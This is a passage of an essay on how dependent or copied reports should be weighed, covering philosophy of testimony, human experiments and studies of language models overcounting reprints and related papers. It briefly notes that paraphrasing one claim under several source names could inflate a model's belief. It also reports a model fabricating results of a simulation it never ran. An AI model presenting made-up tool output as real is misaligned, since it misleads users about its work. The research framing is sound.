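Barnett's first reply is that "peers" could mean people who are equally likely to reason well or people who are equally likely to be right. Someone who blindly copies Beth reasons badly but is right exactly as often as she is. So anyone who defines peers by accuracy still needs a principle about dependence to explain why Chad's answer adds nothing. Barnett acknowledges that this reply doesn't refute Lackey's argument on her own definition of "peer".

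In his second reply, which does not depend on the definition, he imagines two rules of thumb for telling the sex of a chicken, one based on how it moves its head and the other on how it struts. Each rule is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn uses the first rule and judges a chicken to be female. Millions of other people use the second and judge it to be male. They are rational, they have good evidence for their method, and they may never have met. Yet an observer who knows this should think the two answers equally likely, because the only question is which rule has failed on this chicken. Without Dawn, the observer should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether one person or a million people applied the second rule. This is the strongest argument in the exchange, because Lackey cannot call the millions irrational and nobody has copied anyone. It also shows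 that people's judgments can be dependent even if those people have had no contact.

Barnett proposes that a second belief depends completely on a first if, before learning of either, one could be certain that the second would follow given the first. This fits much of what Lackey says about Chad. If he checks Beth's work and has an even chance of catching any mistake, his agreement was not certain in advance, so it adds support. It adds none if he checks but never changes anything. Suppose instead that he only checks whether Beth is generally reliable, and that the observer already knows he approved of her. His approval is then a reason to trust Beth, but his matching answer adds nothing, because the observer would have had just as much reason to trust her if Chad had been ill on the day of the exam.

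A second report can be unpredictable and still add no support, as another of Barnett's cases shows. Chad rolls a die, writes down the opposite of Beth's answer if he rolls a six, and copies her answer otherwise. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and if Beth is reliable he will usually be right. But his answer is no further evidence to someone who has seen hers, because it adds only information about the die. Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong, so Goldman's ratio is 1, as it should be.

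Each additional person's agreement therefore adds support to the extent that the person would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Coady and Lackey show that people who defer to others can meet this standard. They don't show that an opinion adds support when it fails the standard, and the chicken example is good evidence that it doesn't.

### Agreement on an unlikely detail

If two witnesses to a hit-and-run both say that the vehicle was a bus, their agreement is less convincing than if both say that the number on its back was 418. Cohen (1976), in *How Can One Testimony Corroborate Another?*, asked how such support works in general. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, analyze a version they call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an initially less plausible report from several independent witnesses may inspire more confidence than an initially more plausible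 one.

A simple model reproduces the effect. There are *n* equally likely numbers. Each witness names the right one with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the wrong ones at random. If two independent witnesses name the same number, the probability that it is correct is

*r*² ÷ [*r*² + (1 − *r*)² ÷ (*n* − 1)]

If each witness is right half the time, a number reported by one witness has a 0.5 probability of being correct, however many possible numbers there are. If two witnesses agree, the probability rises to 0.90 with ten possible numbers and 0.999 with a thousand. Each number starts out about a hundred times less likely to be correct when there are a thousand, but two mistaken witnesses are also much less likely to choose the same wrong number. This raises the likelihood ratio by a factor of about ten thousand, which more than makes up for the lower starting probability.

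The effect depends on errors being spread over many wrong answers, so it doesn't hold for every improbable claim. Suppose two independent witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If they agree that a claim is true, its probability rises to 84% if it started at 50%, but only to 58% if it started at 20%. Because there is only one wrong answer, errors can't spread out, and a lower starting probability just makes the claim harder to believe. Philosophers have disagreed about how generally Cohen's account holds. Olsson objected to parts of it. Bovens, Hartmann and two colleagues defended Cohen, and Olsson replied that their defense had failed.

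Agreement also doesn't help if each report is worthless on its own. In the bus model, if both witnesses guess at random, the number they agree on is no more likely to be right than any other. Philosophers usually take a family of formal results to show more generally that separate reports must each support a claim to some degree before their agreement can support it. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) examines the limits of those results.

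Even a small chance of copying can greatly weaken the support that agreement provides. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the second witness just repeats the first. When they agree, the проbability that their number is correct is then 0.79 with ten possible numbers and 0.85 with a thousand, compared with 0.90 and 0.999 under full independence. A longer number makes coincidence less likely but doesn't change the chance that one witness overheard the other, so a listener who has not ruled out copying cannot get beyond 0.85 by asking for more detail. Witnesses can also make the same error without any contact, for example if worn paint on the bus makes an 8 look like a 3 to everyone.

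### How people weigh repeated reports

Experiments have tested whether people make these allowances. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate a hidden number using noisy estimates from four computers, A to D. One group saw the four estimates. Another group saw A's estimate and three averages, of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Participants knew how the averages were calculated, so they could double each one and subtract A's estimate to recover the other three. The two groups therefore had the same information. Someone in the second group who just averages the four displayed figures gives A's estimate five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

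Many participants neglected the overlap, so their estimates swung too far. Others corrected for it. Most had the arithmetic skills the task required, but many approached the problem the wrong way, and drawing their attention to the underlying estimates had a large effect. The main difficulty seems to be noticing the dependence and thinking it through.

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil had participants read several articles that supported the same conclusion, a setup closer to Wittgenstein's newspapers. In one condition the articles drew on different primary sources, and in the other they all drew on a single one. Across four experiments, participants were about equally confident in the conclusion under both conditions. This held even when they had just said that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

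Equal confidence does not by itself show overcounting, because participants may instead have doubted that the several sources were independent and given them too little weight. Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes tested this possibility in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022). The illusion appeared when they left the relationship between the sources ambiguous. But participants put more trust in the independent sources when the researchers stressed that the sources had separate data and compared confidence with a baseline that had no consensus.

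How well people account for dependence between sources may also vary with its kind. Two doctors who give the same diagnosis might have read the same test results, talked to each other or had the same training. Pilditch and colleagues point out that all three can produce the same pattern of agreement but call for different adjustments. In the experiments they review, laypeople underestimated how redundant shared evidence makes a second report, but seemed to judge the effect of shared backgrounds more accurately. They also missed cases in which dependent sources provide more information than independent ones.

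## How language models weigh copied and related reports

Researchers can give a language model thousands of versions of one problem, each with a correct answer that can be calculated. This tests for overcounting more directly than most studies of people do. Results vary widely between models, and the same model may count copies correctly in one format and overcount them in another.

### Three reports from one source

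*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* uses an artificial world with two sources and three reports from each. Every report is right 65% of the time, but the four settings differ in whether errors come from the sources or the reports. In the first, the sources are always right and each report independently misstates its source 35% of the time, so the correlation between the errors of two reports from the same source is 0. In the last, each source is wrong 35% of the time and its three reports copy it exactly, so the correlation is 1. The two intermediate settings mix both kinds of error and have correlations of 0.3 and 0.6.

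At a correlation of 0.3, a source is right with probability 0.749, and each report garbles the source's view with probability 0.199. Suppose all three of its reports say that the fact is true. Either the source held that view and no report garbled it, or the source held the opposite view and all three did. The probability of three such reports is

0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387 if the fact is true

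0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135 if the fact is false

The three reports together have a likelihood ratio of 2.87, compared with 0.65/0.35 = 1.86 for a single report. On the log-odds scale, they equal 1.70 single reports. The effective-number formula for normal errors gives a similar figure, 1.88.

The table shows the exact weights for all four settings, in units of one report, and the weights that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, gave to three agreeing reports.

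| Correlation | Second report adds | Third report adds | Exact weight of all three | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports in every setting, and it was overcounting as well as overreacting to evidence. Its weight was 1.3 times the exact one for independent reports and 2.9 times for copies, whereas overreaction alone would multiply every weight by about the same factor. Starting from even odds, a weight of 2.91 gives a probability of 86% instead of the correct 65%. These weights are only approximate because they summarize answers that varied a good deal from case to case.

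Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, made almost no errors. Each answered 2,976 cases, and all but one or two of their answers were within 0.001 of the exact probability. Both gave the three agreeing reports a weight of 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3 and about 1.27 at 0.6. They also treated a copied report exactly like a paraphrased one, and changed their answers by the correct amount when given a new report from the same source.

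GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, had the opposite problem to Haiku and underused the evidence as a whole. More than half of its answers repeated the starting probability given in the prompt. At the two intermediate correlations, it gave three agreeing reports weights of 0.67 and 0.78, less than a single report should get. Its answers did not clearly show that it adjusted for dependence between the reports.

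The models' settings also differed. Opus and Sol reasoned briefly before answering, but Haiku and Luna had this switched off. Haiku could still write out some working in its reply. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told it to give only the answer. Its average reply shrank from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of answers within 0.001 of the exact value fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, two older open models that also had to answer without working, gave three copies weights of 3.4 and 5.5 respectively. Some of the gap between these models and Opus or Sol may therefore be due to how much working each could do.

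The prompt also disclosed the dependence by naming the source of each report and giving the error rates and the correlation, so a model had everything it needed to calculate the answer. The near-perfect scores show that Opus and Sol can allow for dependence once they know about it, but not that they would notice it in ordinary documents. Another follow-up withheld the error rates and the correlation and described the dependence only as one of four verbal levels. Opus came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in only 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435. Some mismatch was unavoidable, since they no longer had the numbers. As the dependence increased, both still gave less weight to a source whose reports agreed, relative to one whose reports split two to one.

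### Why counting each source once can make answers worse

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. The experiment tested one such instruction, which was to take each source and "use only its earliest original report and count it once." This gives the exact answer when the later reports are copies, but discards evidence when they are not.

Suppose the six reports err independently and the starting odds are even. One source reports yes three times, and the other reports no, then yes twice. The five yeses and one no justify a probability of 92%. Under the instruction, only the first report from each source counts, which leaves one yes and one no and a probability of 50%.

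The researchers scored each answer by the squared difference between the model's probability and the exact one. On average, this is how much the answer worsens the Brier score. With independent reports, following the instruction perfectly adds 0.044 to a Brier score that would otherwise be 0.133. Opus and Sol followed it in every case, so their error rose from almost zero to 0.044. It rose less at the intermediate correlations and not at all when the later reports were copies.

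The instruction increased Haiku's error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by 0.030 when they were copies. Luna's error fell by 0.014 with independent reports, although it gave the answer the instruction called for in only 165 of 744 cases. In nearly all of those 165, that answer was the same as the starting probability. The instruction seems to have helped mainly by getting Luna to use the reports at all.

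A developer who checked only whether models followed the instruction would therefore rank Opus and Sol highest, even though it hurt their performance most. A better way to keep one vote per source is to use the majority of each source's three reports. When reports are independent, this reduces performance less than half as much as keeping the earliest report does.

A gentler note had little effect, good or bad. It told the models that a copy adds nothing, that further original reports may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The largest average loss for any of the four models in any setting was 0.0002. But the note reduced Haiku's error on copies by only 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the strict instruction.

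### Copied news

Few prompts include error rates. For example, someone who asks a model about a news story might paste in several articles without knowing where each outlet got its information. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that at least 19% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. In a sample of 150 matches, which they labelled with the help of an AI assistant, most came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or licensed content.

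They then tested four older models on claims about invented people, attributed to invented news outlets, so the models had no prior knowledge of the claims. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models, with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are larger models from Google. Each model judged every claim true or false. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each model accepted after one report, after three identical reports from different outlets, and after three such reports with a note that all were reprints of one wire story.

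| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as expected, because nothing in the prompt distinguished them. The useful comparison is therefore between columns. Reprints add little or nothing to the original report, so the first two columns should be about equal. Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly overcounted the reprints. Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, which left little room for reprints to change its answers.

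Pro's increase from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, but a choice between true and false can hide a change in confidence. When the researchers also allowed "unsure", Pro accepted 11% of the false claims after one report and 59% after three copies, so it probably overcounted the copies too.

Acceptance depended on the outlets as well as the number of copies. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the variety of outlet names, and phi4 to both variety and repetition. With ten copies from ten outlets, the two models accepted 44% and 50% of the claims, less than with three. A model that added up reports would have accepted more claims after ten. When Metales and colleagues attributed the identical texts to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, phi4 and Pro accepted fewer claims,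 which may be a sign of suspicion.

A model that used the note correctly would have returned to its acceptance rate for one report, but none did. Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly responded to the note, while Flash and Pro fell below their one-report rates. With ten copies and the note, Flash accepted 20% of the claims. Pro accepted no claims, even true ones, and answered "unsure" every time that option was available. The note seems to have led Pro to treat the wire story as unreliable instead of counting it once. Pro therefore probably gave copies too much weight without the note, and it certainly gave the original report too little weight with the note.

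Statements about sources can also reduce the weight a language model gives to evidence that is not copied. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* cites another 2026 study, *Copies or Sources?*, in which statements about sources reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds.

### The same words in more records

Search software often cuts a document into passages and gives them to a model as separate records. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested whether this affects how much weight a model gives the text. They showed four small open models four 40-word passages from one document, as one record or as four, keeping the words and their order the same. They measured the passages' influence by comparing the probabilities a model gave to two fixed answers, one of which the passages supported.

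Splitting the text into four records raised the supported answer's share of the probability by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered that share by 9 to 32 points. These models evidently weighted each record as a unit, whether or not it had a separate origin.

Liu and colleagues also compared a record containing one passage with a record containing all four. In seven of eight comparisons, splitting the four passages into separate records raised the supported answer's share more than adding the three extra passages did. Splitting still had an effect in the same direction when the number of record slots and the total length were held constant. In a later test with invented products, however, the effect varied between models and sometimes reversed.

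### Recognizing a shared origin without using it

A study of medical evidence suggests that models sometimes overcount even when they can recognize that two documents have a common origin. A clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report and a later analysis of the same patients. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave models the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the drug erenumab against migraine, and asked which of two further papers came from an independent study. One was a later analysis of STRIVE, and the other reported a separate trial called ARISE. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked ARISE in all ten attempts.

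In a separate conversation, GPT-5.5 received the main STRIVE report and the later STRIVE analysis and had to assess the combined evidence. Its answer included a field for whether the later analysis was independent corroboration, and it wrongly marked the analysis as independent in all five attempts. It made the same error every time for claims about an asthma drug and a kidney-disease treatment, although it again recognized the independent trial every time when asked directly.

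Across nine medical claims, GPT-5.5 correctly handled all 45 control cases in which the prompt repeated a passage exactly or added nothing. It had difficulty with papers that reported on the same patients under different titles, with different wording and results.

The test measured how the model labeled the second paper, so it doesn't show how much that paper raised the model's confidence. Some increase could be justified, since a later analysis may report new outcomes or a longer follow-up, but calling the paper independent corroboration is still wrong. The main result covers only three medical claims. Repeating the same prompt shows that the model was consistent, but it doesn't show that the error is common in medicine.

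In two further cases, Krishna and colleagues showed models the trial identifiers and told them to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still counted the independent trial every time. Unlike the instruction to keep only the earliest report, this instruction let models use everything in both papers. It didn't help two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, which continued to mark the related paper as independent in every attempt.

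A larger study also found that a model can recognize a feature of the evidence without using it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports and measured how often a change in the prompt changed their choice between two answers. Qwen3.8-27B could nearly always identify which of two sources had the better accuracy record, but swapping the records never changed its choices.

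Some of the models gave much more weight to a second speaker with a separate original source than to one who passed on the same report. Repeating a report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 percentage points, and having a second speaker pass it on shifted them by about 6. A second speaker with a separate original source shifted them by 59 points. The corresponding shift was 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 points for GPT-6 Sol.

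But the response depended on how the evidence was arranged. In another part of the study, which also varied the sources' records and the quality of their reports, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point. Sol relied heavily on the records, and swapping those of two conflicting sources reversed its choice every time. Perhaps the records had already settled most of its choices, and a choice between two answers cannot show a change in confidence too small to reverse it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure an exact target for these shifts, so their results show whether a model responded to dependence but not whether it responded by the right amount.

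*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, which tested twelve open models, found an even wider gap between recognizing a problem with evidence and acting on it. One task was to find true and false values that satisfied a list of logical conditions. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when asked to check proposed solutions, but adopted all of the same invalid solutions when a message offered them while it was solving the problem. A model's ability to recognize a problem with its evidence is therefore weak evidence that its final answer will account for that problem.

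### Models that change their minds too little

Overcounting makes a model's confidence change too much, but an earlier study, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025), found that models' confidence changed too little. The study tested models from five families, all with fewer than 15 billion parameters, that had been trained only to predict text and not to act as assistants.

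One test compared completing the sentence "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers recorded the model's probability for each name, then added the information that the speaker preferred reading social observers. They also measured the probability the model assigned to this added sentence after each name. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem, which gives how strongly the added sentence should favor Austen by the model's own estimates.

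Over 6,460 such comparisons, the models' log-odds moved only about 0.3 to 0.5 units for each unit the theorem required, though larger models generally came closer to the correct amount. The method may explain part of this shortfall. Imran and colleagues treat the probability of a phrase as the model's belief in what the phrase says, and they suspect the shortfall is related to how improbable their evidence sentences were. Random error in the estimated likelihood ratios would also make the models appear to respond less than they did.

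Even if the shortfall is real, the study can't rule out overcounting, because it didn't vary whether evidence was repeated. Suppose a model gives every report 40% of its proper weight but treats copies as independent. It would be too cautious after one report. Three copies would move its log-odds 1.2 times as far as one report justifies, which is nearly right, but ten copies would move them four times as far and make the model overconfident.

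*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* identifies another way in which models can give agreement too little weight. In its experiments, a message proposes an answer to a problem on which the model already has some leaning. The formula it fits to the results, in simplified form, is

log-odds after = *w* × log-odds before + strength of the message

A reader who follows Bayes' theorem has a *w* of 1, because new evidence adds to what the reader already had. The models had *w* values between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems, so each message partly erased their earlier leaning.

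If *w* is 0.5, the starting odds are even and both messages have strength 2, the log-odds are 2 after the first message and 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3 after the second. The second message adds half as much as the first, although two independent messages would justify log-odds of 4. In the experiments, the second of two different messages proposing the same answer added roughly 40% to 70% less than the first.

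This happens even when the messages are independent, so it does not by itself show that a model is allowing for a shared origin. A test of whether a model notices dependence has to compare a repeated message with a different one that proposes the same answer. When the study compared them, the models discounted an exact repeat much more than a different second message, so they did respond to the repetition itself.

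### Which models overcount, and when

Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B overcounted most clearly, giving copies far too much weight even when the dependence was spelled out. Llama 3.2 and phi4 overcounted identical news reports from different outlets, and the small models in the record-splitting experiment usually gave the same text more weight when it was split into more pieces. GPT-5.5 handled exact repeats correctly but mistook related papers for independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no overcounting when the prompt stated the dependence in numbers, but none of these experiments tested those two models on ordinary documents whose common origin they would have to infer.

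For the more capable models, the main risk seems to come from reports that share an origin but differ in wording or content. Identical text is a clue to copying, and rewording removes it. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim after three differently worded reports, compared with 76% after three identical ones. Giving more weight to differently worded reports is not necessarily a mistake, because they are more likely to be independent. But someone could use this to make one claim more convincing to the model by paraphrasing it under several names. The pharmacist's three web pages would pose the same difficulty, because they were written in different words for different sites but all derived from one leaflet.

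## What the steps of a reasoning chain are to one another

The reports in those experiments all bore directly on one claim, but some steps of a reasoning chain only set up later steps. Forty steps may therefore contain one long argument, several short ones, or one short argument and a lot of repetition. How much the steps should add to anyone's confidence depends on how they relate to one another.

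### Three roles in one chain

Someone asks a model how many seats are usable in a hall with 24 rows of 17 seats, if 35 seats are broken. The model writes:

1. Twenty rows hold 340 seats and the other four hold 68.
2. 340 + 68 = 408, so the hall has 408 seats.
3. 408 − 35 = 373 usable seats.
4. Another way: 25 rows would hold 425 seats. Taking away one row and the broken seats removes 17 + 35 = 52, which leaves 373.
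5. Check: 408 − 35 = 373, which is correct.

Steps 1 and 2 are *premises* that step 3 needs. If either is wrong, 373 probably is too. Step 4 is a *fresh argument* that reaches the same answer without using 408, so if the addition in step 2 had been wrong, step 4's answer would probably have differed from step 3's. Step 5 is a *re-check* that only repeats the subtraction. If step 2 had given 418, step 3 would have given 383, and step 5 would have confirmed that wrong answer.

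Even the fresh argument is only partly independent, because it uses the same three numbers from the question. If the question mentioned 34 rows and the model misread that number, both routes would lead to the same wrong answer.

Each extra premise gives an argument one more way to fail, whereas a separate argument for the same conclusion can make up for a failure elsewhere. A reader who finds forty steps more convincing than four, without checking which kind of step they are, may therefore be becoming more confident when they should become less so.

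### When every step has to hold

Suppose a conclusion needs twenty steps, each right with probability 0.98. If errors are independent, the whole argument holds with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. Adding more steps of the same quality lowers this further. A longer argument can still be more reliable than a shorter one, since twenty easy steps may replace one hard step that would have been right only half the time.

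The exact rule for a chain of premises is

P(all hold) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

Multiplying the twenty average probabilities gives the same result only if success so far says nothing about the next step. Often it does. Say that half the problems are easy and the model gets every step right, while on the other half each step is right with probability 0.96. The average step is still right 98% of the time, but the chain now holds with probability

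½ × 1 + ½ × 0.96²⁰ = 0.72

If each of twenty steps is right with probability 0.98, the whole argument holds between 60% and 98% of the time, whatever the dependence between the steps. It holds 98% of the time if all the errors fall in the same 2% of chains, and 60% of the time if no chain contains more than one error. After nineteen correct steps the problem is probably an easy one, so the twentieth is right with probability 0.987.

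Dependence that helps a chain of premises weakens corroboration. For any two steps,

P(both right) = 1 − P(first wrong) − P(second wrong) + P(both wrong)

If two steps are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time and both are right 81% of the time. If they always fail together, these figures become 10% and 90%. An argument that needs both steps therefore holds more often when they fail together. But if the steps are separate arguments for the same conclusion, failing together is a drawback, because both are wrong ten times as often.

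### Errors at a few decisive points

The product rule is behind a well-known argument, made by the AI researcher Yann LeCun among others, that language models must fail at long outputs. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is entirely right only 37% of the time, and longer texts approach zero. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that errors gather at a few *key tokens*, such as a factual claim or a logical connective. Grammar and context largely determine the rest. With *k* key tokens among *n*, their formula is

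P(correct) ≈ (1 − error rate at key tokens)ᵏ × (1 − error rate elsewhere)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Concentrating errors in a few key tokens doesn't by itself make a text more likely to be correct. If ten tokens in a hundred each have a 10% chance of being wrong and the others are always right, the average error rate is still 1%, and the text is correct 35% of the time. Concentration helps only if key tokens make up a smaller share of the text as it grows. A text of 1,000 tokens that still has ten key tokens is also correct 35% of the time, compared with about 4 times in 100,000 if every token has a 1% error rate.

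It is uncertain whether key tokens become rarer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. But a token can depend on distant context without being more likely to be wrong, and a constant share of 9% would still give exponential decay, only slower. They present the slower growth in key tokens as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

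Their account also implies that errors cluster. After a mistake at a key token, the later text tends to fit the mistake. If the third of the pharmacist's forty steps makes a false claim about one drug, the remaining thirty-seven may follow validly from it. Their fluency is no evidence for the third step, because they would be just as fluent whether it was true or false.

### Why generated text adds no information

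A more basic objection applies to every step, whatever its role. The data processing inequality is a theorem that post-processing (transforming data without collecting more) "cannot increase information", in the loose wording of *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026). Enlarging a blurred photograph, for example, doesn't recover a number plate that the camera failed to capture.

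Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, apply this to a model that acts as a mathematics tutor. A student who is asked for (−2)² answers −4 instead of 4. Perhaps the student squared the 2 and then put the minus sign back, or perhaps the student multiplied −2 by 2. Both mistakes give −4. If they are equally likely, no diagnosis from this one answer can be right more than half the time, and a longer reasoning chain cannot change that. In symbols,

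P(claim | prompt, weights, chain) = P(claim | prompt, weights)

where the weights are the model's parameters. The equation has conditions. The weights stay the same, the model writes the chain from the prompt and random draws alone, and the draws have nothing to do with the truth of the claim. A new observation breaks these conditions. The tutor could ask for (−3)², for which the two mistakes give −9 and −6.

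The result concerns what a chain can justify. As Xu and Yu point out, it doesn't imply that longer reasoning makes a model overconfident, and experiments are needed to find out how confidence actually changes. The result also applies only to someone who already knows what the weights contain. The pharmacist doesn't, so a model's first answer can give the pharmacist information that the model learned in training. More text cannot supply a fact about the drugs that neither the prompt nor the weights reflect.

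### What a limited reasoner learns by computing

The equation also holds for the seats in the hall, though it seems absurd there. The question fixes the answer, so the chain adds no information about it, yet most people don't know the answer until they have done the calculation. The equation describes a reader who has already worked out everything that follows from the information given.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose output depends either on a coin toss that nobody saw or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Thinking can settle the digit but not how the coin landed. Uncertainty about the digit is called *logical uncertainty*.

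Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about a digit that can be calculated. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is 7, in the logician's sense that the first cannot be true and the second false, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem to I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners.

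Ian Hacking offered another solution in 1967, and *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops it. In this solution, a possibility stays open for a person until their own observation or reasoning rules it out, even if it is logically impossible. Pettigrew's example is a student who checks whether a formula with two variables is always true by working through the four rows of its truth table. The student may reasonably become surer with each row that comes out true.

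Suppose the student starts with a 50% probability that the formula is true in every row, and that if it fails, it fails in exactly one of the four rows, each equally likely. As the rows come out true, the probability rises to 57%, 67%, 80% and then 100%. Each row rules out one way the formula could fail, even though the student has observed nothing new about the world. Checking the first row again could only rule out a mistake in the first check.

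Reasoning can therefore justify more confidence even when it adds no new information in the technical sense. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements long before anyone can prove them, although they describe it as impractical. No comparable rule is available for a language model's chain. In the pharmacist's case, a chain might usefully combine two claims in the model's weights, that one drug blocks an enzyme and that the body needs this enzyme to clear the other drug. But the chain can't establish whether either claim is false without further evidence.

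### When a step brings in something from outside

A retrieved web page is a new observation, so the information argument has to be redone with the page included. A recent trial report could contain information the pharmacist needs that no amount of reasoning from older training text would produce. But a page based on the same leaflet as the training text would mostly repeat that text.

The output of a calculator or a program follows from its input, so it adds no evidence about the world. It can still resolve logical uncertainty, and its errors differ from the model's. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models had to calculate probabilities from evidence. On hard problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro typically set up the problem correctly and recognized that an exact calculation was infeasible, but then made up the results of a random simulation it had not run. Those results looked like a tool's output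 but had no connection to the right answer. When the model could execute code, it ran the simulation properly and matched the reference solution.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on why models so often correct themselves mid-sentence, argues that self-correction is a genuine ability only when it rests on something concrete, such as a tool result or a retrieved fact. That seems too strict, because a second look can catch a slip without any tool. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) supports a weaker claim, reporting that models correct themselves less effectively alone than with outside feedback. A tool doesn't guarantee independence either, because if the model enters 24 rows instead of 34 into a calculator, the result will confirm the wrong number of seats.

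### Checking one's own reasoning

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume considers a mathematician who has just found a proof. The mathematician grows more confident with every rereading, more confident still when friends approve the proof, and most confident once the learned world accepts it. Hume calls this growth in confidence "nothing but the addition of new probabilities". He also remarks that merchants structure their accounts to get more security than an accountant's skill alone can give. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, each amount is entered twice and the totals must match, so many errors show up as a mismatch.

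Goldman's condition for a second witness shows what each rereading is worth. The likelihood ratio of a re-check that finds no error is

P(check passes | answer right) ÷ P(check passes | answer wrong)

A re-check is evidence that an answer is right to the extent that it would have failed if the answer were wrong. Suppose a model's first answers are right 80% of the time. Half of its errors are slips, which a re-check always catches, and half come from a false premise that re-checks never test. Right answers always pass. The first successful re-check raises the probability that the answer is right from 0.80 to 0.89. Later ones add nothing, because an error that survives the first will survive them all. Someone who treated ten successful re-checks as independent would calculate a probability of 0.9998.

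Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition in a different way in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*. In their simplified mathematical model, a reasoner checks each step and tries again whenever it rejects one. They prove that this improves accuracy only if the share of right steps it rejects and the share of wrong steps it accepts add up to less than 1. In other words, the checker must accept right steps more often than wrong ones, so it only has to do better than guessing.

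If the checker rejects 10% of right steps and accepts half of the wrong ones, the probability that the twenty-step chain is correct, at 0.98 per step, rises from 0.67 to 0.80. If it accepts 90% of the wrong steps, the probability stays at 0.67. These figures assume unlimited retries with the same chances each time, which would not be true of a model that returns to the same false premise at every attempt. Yu and colleagues also consider reasoners that can go back several steps. In Sudoku, a guess may look fine until it leads to a contradiction, so a later step can test an earlier one that it depends on.

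Hume also argues from the same starting point that checking should destroy confidence. A judgment about one's own reliability is fallible too, so it needs a further judgment, which introduces a further doubt. He argues that repeating this forever leads to "a total extinction of belief and evidence". He doesn't think anyone really loses all belief this way, and he takes the argument to show that belief doesn't rest on reason alone. *Hume's Pivotal Argument* (2018) separates this regress from the more plausible argument it builds on, that even a proof should leave some doubt because people make mistakes in proofs.

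Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, locate the flaw in a missing term. Let A be the claim that a long sum comes to 500,500, and B the judgment that A is probably true. Many commentators have calculated the probability of A as P(A | B) × P(B), and every new doubt adds another factor below 1. But A can be true even if B is mistaken, so the correct rule is

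P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

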